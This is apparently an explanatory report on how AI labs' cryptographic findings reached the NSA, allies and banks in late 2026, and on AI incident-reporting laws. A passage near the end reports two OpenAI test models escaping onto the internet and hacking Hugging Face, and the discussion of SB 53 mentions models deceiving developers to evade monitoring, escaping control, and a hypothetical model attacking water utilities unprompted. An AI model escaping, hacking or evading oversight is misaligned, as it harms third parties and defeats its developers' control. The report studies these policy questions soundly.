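He also noticed that the advisory permitted a common hybrid of ML-KEM and Curve25519, although the NSA had previously discouraged hybrids. A hybrid combines an old method with a new one so that a connection stays secret as long as either method remains secure. The change is good evidence that the NSA was in a hurry, because that hybrid is the most widely available option. It is only weak evidence about whether Curve25519 is secure, since ML-KEM would protect the connection even if the curve failed.

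Ryan Hurst, who has worked on migrations of this kind, was less sure that the same list pointed to a new attack. NSA guidance from May 2025 already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected the same choices without one. Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer, objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommended algorithms a decade ago, according to int08h. Matthew Garrett, a security developer, added that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so an omission doesn't mean an algorithm is unsafe. These are strong objections to relying on the list alone, since it isn't evidence of a new attack if the NSA would have written the same list anyway.

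Better evidence for Valsorda's conclusion arrived the next day. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, reported that a "reliable source" had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. The source is anonymous and gave him no details. Google's Chrome team also announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. Google's decision is stronger evidence than Schneier's report because it singles out one curve, will require real work from website owners and suppliers, and comes from a company that had been in the private talks. It still doesn't confirm the conclusion, and Google could have chosen the date as part of a wider clean-up.

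When asked what administrators should assume was affected, Prince gave a broader answer, naming any system that uses RSA or elliptic curves. But the Financial Times reported on 3 December that the discovery does not affect RSA. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) compares that report with the NSA's advice. Bellovin also took the agency's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring large numbers. Prince, an executive who had attended a briefing, therefore gave an answer that fits the later reporting less well than the one Valsorda drew from public documents.

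Prince's answer may be sound advice even if it describes the discovery poorly, since he was asked what to assume and both families of algorithms will need replacing before large quantum computers arrive. But the difference between his reading and Valsorda's mattered to anyone with a small staff. If Valsorda was right, a company whose equipment can't yet use ML-DSA should switch its certificates from P-256 to RSA as a temporary measure, but if Prince was right, the switch would be wasted effort. Because of the secrecy, that company had to choose between the two readings, while a well-funded attacker could work on both.

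### Bitcoin and the markets

Bitcoin was an obvious worry because its owners authorise payments with signatures on a 256-bit elliptic curve, and anyone who could work out a wallet's secret key could spend the money in it. By midday in London on 3 December, the morning after the warning, bitcoin had hit a two-year low, according to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*. That day four wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoin to newer, safer kinds of address, CoinDesk reported in a passage that Tsai quotes. Other cryptocurrencies fell as well, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply.

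Reuters wrote that the announcement "triggered" bitcoin's decline. The timing supports that, and the warning probably had some effect. But the two-year low doesn't show how far the price fell after the NSA published, because a price that was already weak could reach a new low with only a small drop. Traders also had other alarming news that week. Anthropic had published the lattice papers, The Information had reported OpenAI's pause, and rumours were spreading that AI was about to settle P versus NP, a 55-year-old problem with large implications for encryption. Prince's post then suggested that almost everything was at risk. Separating these causes would require comparing bitcoin's price in the minutes around each announcement with the prices of similar assets that do not depend on elliptic curves.

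The four wallets are even weaker evidence, because their owners may have moved the coins in response to either the warning or the older worry about quantum computers that CoinDesk mentioned.

The reaction shows that advance knowledge of the finding was worth money. Anyone briefed before 2 December who expected such a fall could have sold bitcoin or bought shares in security companies. Officials who brief companies on a finding like this need to record who learned of it and when, and clearly instruct those people not to trade.

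### Whom the officials told first

On the first of the five decisions, the companies did better than Anthropic had in April. The NSA could judge the claim because it employs many of the world's best cryptographers, and it could warn the people most exposed because it is responsible for the networks holding the secrets that must be kept longest. CAISI could connect the finding to the models' other capabilities.

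Telling the NSA first is awkward in one respect, because the agency also breaks codes. It could use an unpublished weakness in foreign governments' encryption to read their communications, so it may want to keep the weakness secret for longer than defenders would like. In this case, to its credit, it warned the public earlier than the companies anticipated. But neither the NSA nor the companies have given dates, so the public cannot tell how long the agency had known. Also telling an agency whose only job is defence, such as CISA, would be a sensible safeguard. CISA signed the joint statement, but it is unclear when it learned of the discoveries.

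The claim has reasonable support. Two competing companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, found weaknesses separately. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the chief technical officer of Britain's NCSC, which the NSA had briefed, calling the discovery "new" and "valid". That is more checking than officials had done before they called in the banks. But the companies have not said whether they found the same weakness, so their results may not confirm each other.

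The choice of companies to brief was also sensible. Together the eight run much of the world's cloud computing and make the main phone and computer operating systems and the most popular browser. When they change their software, hundreds of millions of people get better encryption without having to understand why. But the list omits banks and the foundations behind open-source security software, which other companies build into their products. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was also not among the signatories, and it sped up its own plans after the announcement. If officials did not brief such groups separately, some of the engineers with the most work to do learned of the warning from a press release.

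### Did secrecy give defenders time?

The case for secrecy is based on how slowly encryption changes. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, a system that signs the internet's address records to prevent forgery. The White House budget office told federal agencies to adopt it by December 2009, and almost seventeen years later NIST could still find federal domains without it. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published their methods in the autumn, attackers could have started work at once, years before defenders finished making changes. In their joint statement, the companies argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. VandeHei called the episode "smart, proactive thinking".

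This argument is convincing for keeping the method of attack secret, but weaker for keeping the existence of the finding secret. A company that keeps a software flaw secret is usually waiting for one supplier to write a repair. Here the replacement standards had been available since 2024, and the remaining work falls to thousands of organisations that will hurry only if told to. Each month of silence therefore delayed their work by a month and let foreign agencies record more traffic protected by the weaker algorithms. An earlier general warning would have been better if the companies had solid results in the summer, but if they had only rapid progress to report, officials were right to wait for something definite before alarming everybody.

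Keeping the existence of a finding secret has some value, because a rival who learns that a problem has a solution, and roughly where it lies, will put more people and computers on it. The warning of 2 December revealed both, and Valsorda's reading of it narrowed down where the solution might lie. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the companies' work, VandeHei reported. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 4 December that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. The companies say that they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. If a foreign intelligence service has already copied the files, the secrecy now mostly keeps the findings from defenders.

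Withholding the more serious finding also prevents independent experts from checking it, in a field that normally relies on public testing. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Outside cryptographers could assess the lattice result within a day because Anthropic published it. They cannot say whether the withheld finding extends to P-384, which the NSA recommends as a stopgap, or how quickly someone might improve it. Valsorda was planning for the possibility that attacks on elliptic curves or RSA would improve within weeks.

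More checking is possible without publishing an attack. Officials could let a few university cryptographers examine the work under a secrecy agreement and then state publicly how practical it is. The companies could also publish a hash of their papers, as Anthropic did in April for unrepaired software flaws. Publishing the hash now would not reveal the date of discovery, which the companies want to keep private.

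### Unseen review and the pause

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and sometimes slows them down. He wrote that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or explain what rejection involves, which could be anything from advice a company chose to follow to an order it felt it had to obey.

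Even the mildest version raises an accountability problem, because testing before release is officially voluntary. If the government can in practice stop a release, the company should know what standard it failed and how to challenge the decision, and Congress should be able to ask whether officials treat competitors alike. The main defence of the NSA's role is its competence. VandeHei argued that no other federal agency has the staff and technical skill to test the best models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. That is a good reason to involve the NSA, but it does not explain why the existence of the review, as opposed to the results of particular tests, should be secret.

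The pause on research is harder to judge. According to a summary by Anthropic and OpenAI, the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in Fortune that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not.

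How far Goldwasser is right depends on how rivals would find the weaknesses. If they can do so with their own models, an American pause deprives defenders of warning without delaying anyone else. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a rival mainly needs a sufficiently capable model. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead. If rivals would depend on stolen American work, however, a pause does slow them, because the results they would steal do not yet exist. Better security at the companies would also slow them without stopping the research, but it takes time to build.

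A broad pause also interrupts testing of the replacement encryption standards. Chen's warning to OpenAI staff covered lattice problems as well as factoring, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on lattices. The government is therefore asking everyone to move quickly to new standards while some of the most capable tools for finding faults in them go unused. Valsorda took some comfort from Anthropic's lattice papers because the companies had been looking hard at the new standards and the best attack they had found was impractical. A narrower pause would keep most of the benefit while letting this work continue under tight security, with prompt reporting to the government.

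The NSA is considering stricter measures. According to Reuters' sources, it has shown the companies draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, give the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results, and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that decisions about "who sees what when" rightly belong to the government.

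The companies employ many foreign researchers, who would need exemptions or would have to leave the work to American colleagues. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could have their own results classified and lose the right to read them. Clearances are common for people who work on government contracts, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

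The United States has tried to contain cryptography before. In the 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a munition, and the engineer Phil Karn found that he could export a book containing the source code of several ciphers but needed a licence to send the same code abroad on a floppy disk. The government relaxed the rules in 2000. The case for the new rules is stronger because they would restrict methods of attack, whereas the old ones restricted methods of protection, which become more useful as more people adopt them. The new rules may be no easier to enforce, because a mathematical argument is even easier to copy than a disk, and a researcher in another country may discover it independently.

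## What other governments were told about the encryption findings

The United States privately told Britain about the encryption discovery. Much of the European Union seems to have learned of it from the NSA's public warning on 2 December 2026. Both gave their citizens nearly the same advice, but British officials could say which rumours were wrong.

### What Britain could confirm

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that his agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. He said it was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use today. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He said questions about who had made the discovery and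 why the details were secret were "for NSA".

Even so, Whitehouse clarified more than the US agencies had. He said the discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers that Anthropic had published on Monday. Anthropic and OpenAI did not make that distinction publicly until Saturday. Whitehouse also expected any attack to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals. That fits Valsorda's suggestion that an attack may be barely practical, but Whitehouse gave no reasons for his forecast, and other people may improve the method.

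His word "valid" deserves some trust because GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, employs its own cryptographers. Its mathematicians secretly developed a form of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics did. But Whitehouse did not say whether GCHQ's cryptographers had checked the new result themselves. If they relied on the NSA's judgement, Britain's confirmation is not an independent check.

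The date of the American briefing is not public. On Tuesday 1 December the NCSC was commenting only on the lattice papers. On Wednesday, the day of the US advisory, it published a response from its chief executive, Richard Horne, calling for "urgent action". The speed suggests the agency had some notice, though a press office can write a short statement in an afternoon. The deadlines, which Whitehouse said "aren't optional", stayed the same: a migration plan by 2028, the most important systems moved by January 2031 and everything else by 2035.

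### Why an ally can confirm a finding but not explain it

Intelligence agencies share reports under a rule called originator control, which lets the agency that supplies a report decide who else may read it. An NSA report sent to Britain is marked with the countries allowed to receive it, and British officials must ask the NSA before showing it to Germany, a bank or a journalist. The NSA may refuse, or it may approve a shorter version. Whitehouse's answers fit this rule. He could repeat a few facts, and he referred every other question to the owner of the information.

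Breaking the rule can strain relations between allies even when the facts are already public. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs summarising what US agencies had told British intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. Although an American court had already published findings about his treatment, the White House said it was deeply disappointed and that the judgment would complicate intelligence sharing. In 2013 Parliament restricted such disclosures.

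A government in this position can urge people to act faster without revealing why, by pointing to advice it has already published. British officials often did this in December. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's spokesperson said that the NSA's advice was consistent with warnings the NCSC had given for some time, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*. The approach protects the secret but isn't very persuasive, because a finance director who ignored the timetable in November received the same one in December, in a firmer tone.

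Originator control makes the most sense when a leak would expose an agent or an intercepted phone line, but the encryption findings came from research by Anthropic and OpenAI. Unless a contract or a secrecy order prevented it, the companies could have told allied governments themselves, and Britain's AI Security Institute already tests Anthropic's models. It is not public whether the companies did so. The NSA's draft rules might stop companies from telling allies directly by giving the agency the first look at important results. Large companies and independent experts say such controls would hurt national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

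### The European Union

According to Zerkalo.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Politico's reporting, European officials had to compare risks and reassure the public without enough reliable information. Governments were discussing the American warning with one another, and the European Commission was consulting internally. Politico compared the situation with the spring, when Europe had to interpret partial news from the United States about Claude Mythos.

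The Commission's computer systems failed on the morning of Thursday 3 December. At the midday press conference, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, blamed overnight maintenance and denied that there had been a cyberattack. The Commission also said that it shared the NSA's concerns. Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν*, reports that the Commission kept its 2030 target for protecting critical infrastructure but did not make clear whether it had started to upgrade its own encryption.

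National agencies differed in tone. Germany's agency saw no immediate large-scale threat, but it called for a rapid move to quantum-safe encryption and said it was still reviewing claims that encryption had been broken, according to EUalive's *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears*. Two days later, Italy's agency raised the alarm and called for measures to protect national and international systems, according to Euronews' *Угроза системам шифрования* (2026).

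Washington may have told some EU governments something. France and Germany have long worked with the NSA, and an agency that had received a classified report might not be free to admit it. Still, it would be odd for the German agency to announce its review if it already had a full American analysis. The most specific complaint in the Politico account comes from Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the Catholic University of Leuven. He wondered whether outsiders would ever see the work, and expected the most important information to arrive late.

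A network manager in Munich received almost the same instructions as one in Manchester. The private briefing probably helped Britain most with decisions the public cannot see, such as which military and diplomatic links to replace first. A German official without a briefing would have had to make those decisions from the NSA's list of algorithms, which bloggers were also using.

### China and other countries outside the partnerships

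No public evidence suggests that the United States privately warned China. American officials feared that China would steal the research, so a briefing seems very unlikely. The other Five Eyes members may well have received the same report as the British government, but that is a guess based on how the alliance usually works.

China has as much reason to worry as any other country, because its national standard for public-key cryptography, SM2, uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. If the discovery weakens 256-bit curves in general, as some outside cryptographers suspect, it probably weakens SM2 too. Advice to adopt the American post-quantum standards is less useful to China, which began looking for its own algorithms in 2025. Russia's signature standard also relies on elliptic curves.

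The NSA may be content with that, since it collects Chinese communications and would lose access to some of them if China changed its encryption quickly. But publishing the advisory already gave up part of the advantage, because China has cryptographers who can search for the weakness themselves.

Smaller countries have less capacity to do so. Their citizens will get better encryption when American companies update phones and browsers, as Whitehouse said of the British public, but nobody will automatically update a national identity card or a tax office's server. Governments that run these systems need to know which to replace first, but most of the detail in the public warning was about American national security systems.

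### What British supervisors told the banks

British financial regulators spoke to the industry several times that week, but the dates make it doubtful that they were passing on the NSA's secret.

The first message came before Anthropic published its lattice papers on 30 November. That morning, Clancy (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* that the Bank had stressed the need for speed at an industry roundtable.

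On Tuesday 1 December Katharine Braddick, head of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that regulators were concerned about recent cryptographic research. She said firms should have contingency plans. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) places her remarks after Anthropic's four papers and before the NSA's advisory. Her advice also suits the lattice finding, because if the new standards might one day weaken, banks need to be able to replace them too. The NCSC calls this cryptographic agility, the ability to change algorithms without redesigning the whole system, and recommended it that Thursday in *Cryptographic agility*.

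On Wednesday 2 December the Bank held the first meeting of its Systemic Resilience Council, which brings regulators together with senior people from financial firms and their infrastructure providers. Two people briefed on the discussion told Reuters that the Bank urged lenders to adopt post-quantum cryptography as quickly as possible, according to Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026). The Bank set no new deadline. The effort covers banks, payment and settlement systems, and important suppliers such as cloud companies, according to The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026).

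The NSA published its advisory the same day. The hour of the meeting is not public, but London is five hours ahead of Washington, so a morning meeting would probably have come first. It is also unclear whether anyone at the Bank had heard about the classified finding from the NCSC. Telling banks to hurry towards the new standards makes more sense as a response to a weakness in the old ones than to the lattice papers, which concerned the new ones. But the older worry about quantum computers is enough to explain the message, since the Bank had given similar advice days earlier and its Financial Policy Committee already wanted the most important institutions to move faster than the national timetable.

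The council was a good idea regardless of what the Bank knew. The Bank had planned it in its November stability report, and Braddick mentioned the meeting publicly the day before. Bankers arriving for a scheduled meeting are unlikely to cause alarm, unlike the American chief executives called to the Treasury in April. The details still reached Reuters within two days, so giving a written summary to the firms that did not attend would have sacrificed little secrecy.

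By Friday the chair of Parliament's technology committee had called for urgent regulation, according to Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026).

### The global financial watchdogs

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators worldwide. Its deputy secretary general, Martin Moloney, told a conference in London on 3 December that it was "not obvious or clear how we get to where we need to" in supervising banks' defences against new methods of hacking and decryption. According to The Jerusalem Post, he explained that governments treat these risks as matters of national security and may disagree about what to do.

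The FSB's membership makes this worse, because it includes the central banks and finance ministries of both the United States and China. The FSB therefore cannot receive a report that the NSA has shared only with close allies. It can still agree on how much capital a bank should hold, because those figures are not secret, but Moloney doubted that more capital was the right protection against cyberattacks. Capital absorbs financial losses, but a bank whose customers' signatures anyone can forge has to stop taking payments, however much capital it has.

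He expected national cybersecurity centres to play an important part. That may work where the centre and the bank regulator talk to each other, as they do in Britain, but it makes each country's banks depend on what its own intelligence service has learned. Switzerland is outside both the Five Eyes and the EU. Its regulator, FINMA, told its institutions the same day to plan their migration in advance, citing a survey that found many had no concrete strategy. Neither the survey nor the advice required secret information, and most banks still have to complete their planning first.

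### Should the United States have told more countries?

The risk of a leak grows with each government that receives the secret. If each had, for illustration, a 2 percent chance of leaking it or losing it to spies before defenders changed their systems, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 percent with the Five Eyes alone. Adding the 27 members of the EU would raise it to 48 percent. A leaked method can't be recalled, and anyone who has recorded old traffic could use it at once. This is a strong argument for keeping the mathematics within a very small group, perhaps smaller than the Five Eyes.

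That argument is much weaker as a reason to withhold everything else. Most of what a European agency needed to know on 2 December was harmless to share: the discovery is real, it affects methods in use, it has nothing to do with Anthropic's papers, and criminals are unlikely to exploit it soon. Whitehouse told reporters all of this a day later. The NSA could have sent the same four points to EU cyber agencies a few hours before it published, so that the agencies could answer their own press on Thursday without guessing.

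Shared infrastructure is another reason to tell more countries. All eight companies that signed the joint appeal in December were American. European companies such as Infineon, NXP and Thales make many of the secure chips in the world's bank cards and passports, which are among the hardest products to change after sale. Most of the designers of ML-KEM, the replacement, worked at European institutions. Leaving these companies and researchers out slows repairs and removes some of the best available checkers.

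Trust between the US and Europe was already low. *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) describes the White House's failed attempt to annex Greenland, a Danish territory, in early 2026 as a turning point for European officials. Cryptographers also have an older reason for distrust, because documents leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the NSA had put a back door into a random number generator in an American standard. NIST later withdrew the generator. This history will make it harder for the NSA to persuade foreigners to change their encryption for reasons it won't give. Washington, in turn, may be less willing to share secrets with governments it is quarrelling with. Sending the harmless facts would be an easy way to begin repairing trust, since it requires little trust from either side.

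### Could the AI institutes or the G20 carry a warning?

Governments have built one international body for testing AI, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Britain coordinates the network, which has since replaced "safety institutes" in its name with "advanced AI measurement, evaluation and science". Its founding mission statement lists research, testing, common guidance and the inclusion of more countries. In joint exercises, several institutes test the same model and compare their methods, for example to see whether a model behaves as safely in Korean as in English.

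None of this is designed for emergencies. The mission statement sets up no duty office or secure line, and members share test results only "as appropriate", with no rule about when a member must warn the others. By contrast, the International Health Regulations require countries to notify the World Health Organization of certain health emergencies within 24 hours.

The network would have been more useful in April, after the Mythos announcement, than in December. In April, several institutes could have run the same hacking tests and published a common estimate, giving European governments better information than press reports. Assessing an attack on elliptic curves, by contrast, takes specialist cryptographers, most of whom work in universities or for agencies like the NSA. The institutes could still pass on a short unclassified notice about such an attack, because their staff already know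 one another and the EU is a member of the network.

Britain's newer proposal is the Manchester Compact, which Burnham announced on 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The disclosure part comes closest to what was needed in the encryption case. But the compact as announced has no alert system, and an agreement limited to incidents would not have covered either of the year's American cases.

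Because the G20 includes China, Russia and India, it is better suited to sharing public warnings than secrets. The United States would have to take part because the leading AI companies are American, but it declined to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit, as did Britain. A modest agreement might still attract both the United States and China. Each country would name an office that can be reached at any hour, and would send the others its public advice on a dangerous capability no later than it gives that advice to its own citizens.

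## What AI companies must report to governments

As far as anyone knows, Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered what they told the US government about weaknesses in encryption. The main laws on advanced AI, in California, New York and the European Union, require companies to report accidents and describe how they assess risks. A company that finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model can usually stay silent for weeks or months without breaking these laws.

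### Three laws and their triggers

California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to report it to the police or another suitable authority.

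All but one of these types of incident involve actual harm. Someone is hurt because a model's trained parameters were stolen or tampered with, or because a developer lost control of a model, or a "catastrophic risk" comes true. The exception is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

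A risk counts as catastrophic if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. It must also arise in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
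- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires one type of report even when there has been no incident. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses.

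New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after changes that brought it closer to California's law. Both states define catastrophic risk in the same way (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's expertise would help more with a finding about payment systems than with one about water pumps. The final law omits outside audits and whistleblower protection (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). In July, Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers, with its own reporting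 requirements (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires developers of these models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

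The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. Developers then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A company that declines to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, must show in some other way that it complies with the EU AI Act.

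| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exemptions for trade secrets and computer security | Officials must protect trade secrets and security information |
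| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's maximum fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's revenue. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face an EU fine of €300 million.

### Voluntary channels

The US government also learns about models through CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, and other companies followed. The agreements give government researchers access to major models before and after release, so the researchers may discover a dangerous capability themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary agreements. This access is probably the quickest official route for a new finding to reach a government, but it depends on the company providing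 the right model in time.

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

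Jay Clayton chairs the administration's AI task force, which also includes Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The membership suits emergency briefings well because Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies and Bessent called the April bank meeting. Reuters reported that in early December the task force gave the six companies until the end of the month to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

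The AI task force's work on reporting has so far concerned attacks that use AI. On 12 November it discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report them, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

### A dangerous finding before any harm

In the hypothetical case of the unreleased model that can take over water utilities' pump controllers, nobody has attacked a utility, and the model has not deceived its developer.

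In California this finding isn't a critical safety incident, so neither the 15-day nor the 24-hour deadline applies. It may still reach the state through the summary of risks from internal use. If employees already use the model as a coding assistant with internet access, it might attack a utility without anyone telling it to, and contaminated water could seriously injure more than 50 people. A large developer that reaches this conclusion in a risk assessment must include it in its next summary. If the last summary went out the day before the discovery, the next could be three months away, and open-weight models may have caught up by then.

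SB 53 doesn't define internal use, so it is less clear whether the duty applies when a developer runs the model only in a sealed test. The summary also doesn't have to cover the risk that customers will misuse the model after release. A large developer must publish a separate summary of its assessment of that risk, but only when it releases the model, and it may remove passages to protect public safety or national security.

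The encryption findings fit the law even less well. A model that gives a mathematician a new attack on elliptic curves hasn't helped to make one of the listed weapons, carried out a cyberattack or escaped anyone's control. The finding would fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk even if a foreign agency used the method to read diplomatic messages for years. The definition also excludes cyberattacks that a human hacker directs using a model like Claude Mythos.

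If the pump finding does appear in a summary, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives it through its cybersecurity centre. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the centre's portal. SB 53 lets the office pass incident reports to the federal government but gives no such permission for the summaries, which it restricts to staff with a specific need to know. An official who wanted to warn the EPA would therefore need to consult a lawyer first.

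From January, the same will probably be true for a developer in New York, where the shorter deadline applies only if there is an incident.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may therefore know that the model exists before anyone discovers a dangerous capability, such as the ability to disrupt a pump. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice also send a detailed report on the model's risks around the time they put it on the EU market. That report should include the discovery, but a developer that only uses the model internally may never have to send one. The Commission can demand information, but it would need some reason to ask.

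The voluntary channels don't fill the gap. A developer with a CAISI agreement could report the finding the same afternoon, and probably would if it valued the relationship, but it would face no penalty for waiting. The Accord's controls and audits might make it harder to keep the finding quiet inside the company, but they don't provide a way to warn water utilities.

SB 53 could also bring information to governments in two indirect ways. First, large developers must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and the state can fine them for breaking it. If a company promised in its framework to tell CAISI within a day of crossing a threshold, that voluntary report would become a legal duty. The company could later delete the promise, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. Second, the law protects employees who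 work on these risks if they tell a federal authority or the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

Even real break-ins by AI models have fallen outside the reporting requirements of California's SB 53. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, but the company disclosed it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake.

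OpenAI, which once opposed the law, has asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. According to Constantin, OpenAI's proposed trigger is conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That would cover another Hugging Face break-in but probably not the pump finding, since a model that attacks a controller in a laboratory has done nothing to a third party.

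### What protects companies that share information

The reporting laws do little to ensure that warnings reach those who can act on them. California's office may pass on an incident report but doesn't have to. From January 2027 it must produce an annual report for the governor and legislature with anonymised totals, which would be too late and too general to help a utility. Banking has a similar imbalance. Banks must tell regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours. Regulators have promised to tell banks about their own data breaches within 72 hours, but *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) points out that this promise is in a memo that nobody can enforce.

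The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does more to move warnings in both directions. It told federal agencies to set up ways of sharing threat information with companies, including classified information for people with clearances. It also protects companies that share such information with the government or one another:

- People cannot sue a company for sharing information in the way the Act prescribes.
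- Competitors can exchange threat information without breaking antitrust law.
- Journalists and rivals cannot obtain the information through freedom of information requests.
- Regulators cannot use it to punish lawful activity by the company that supplied it.

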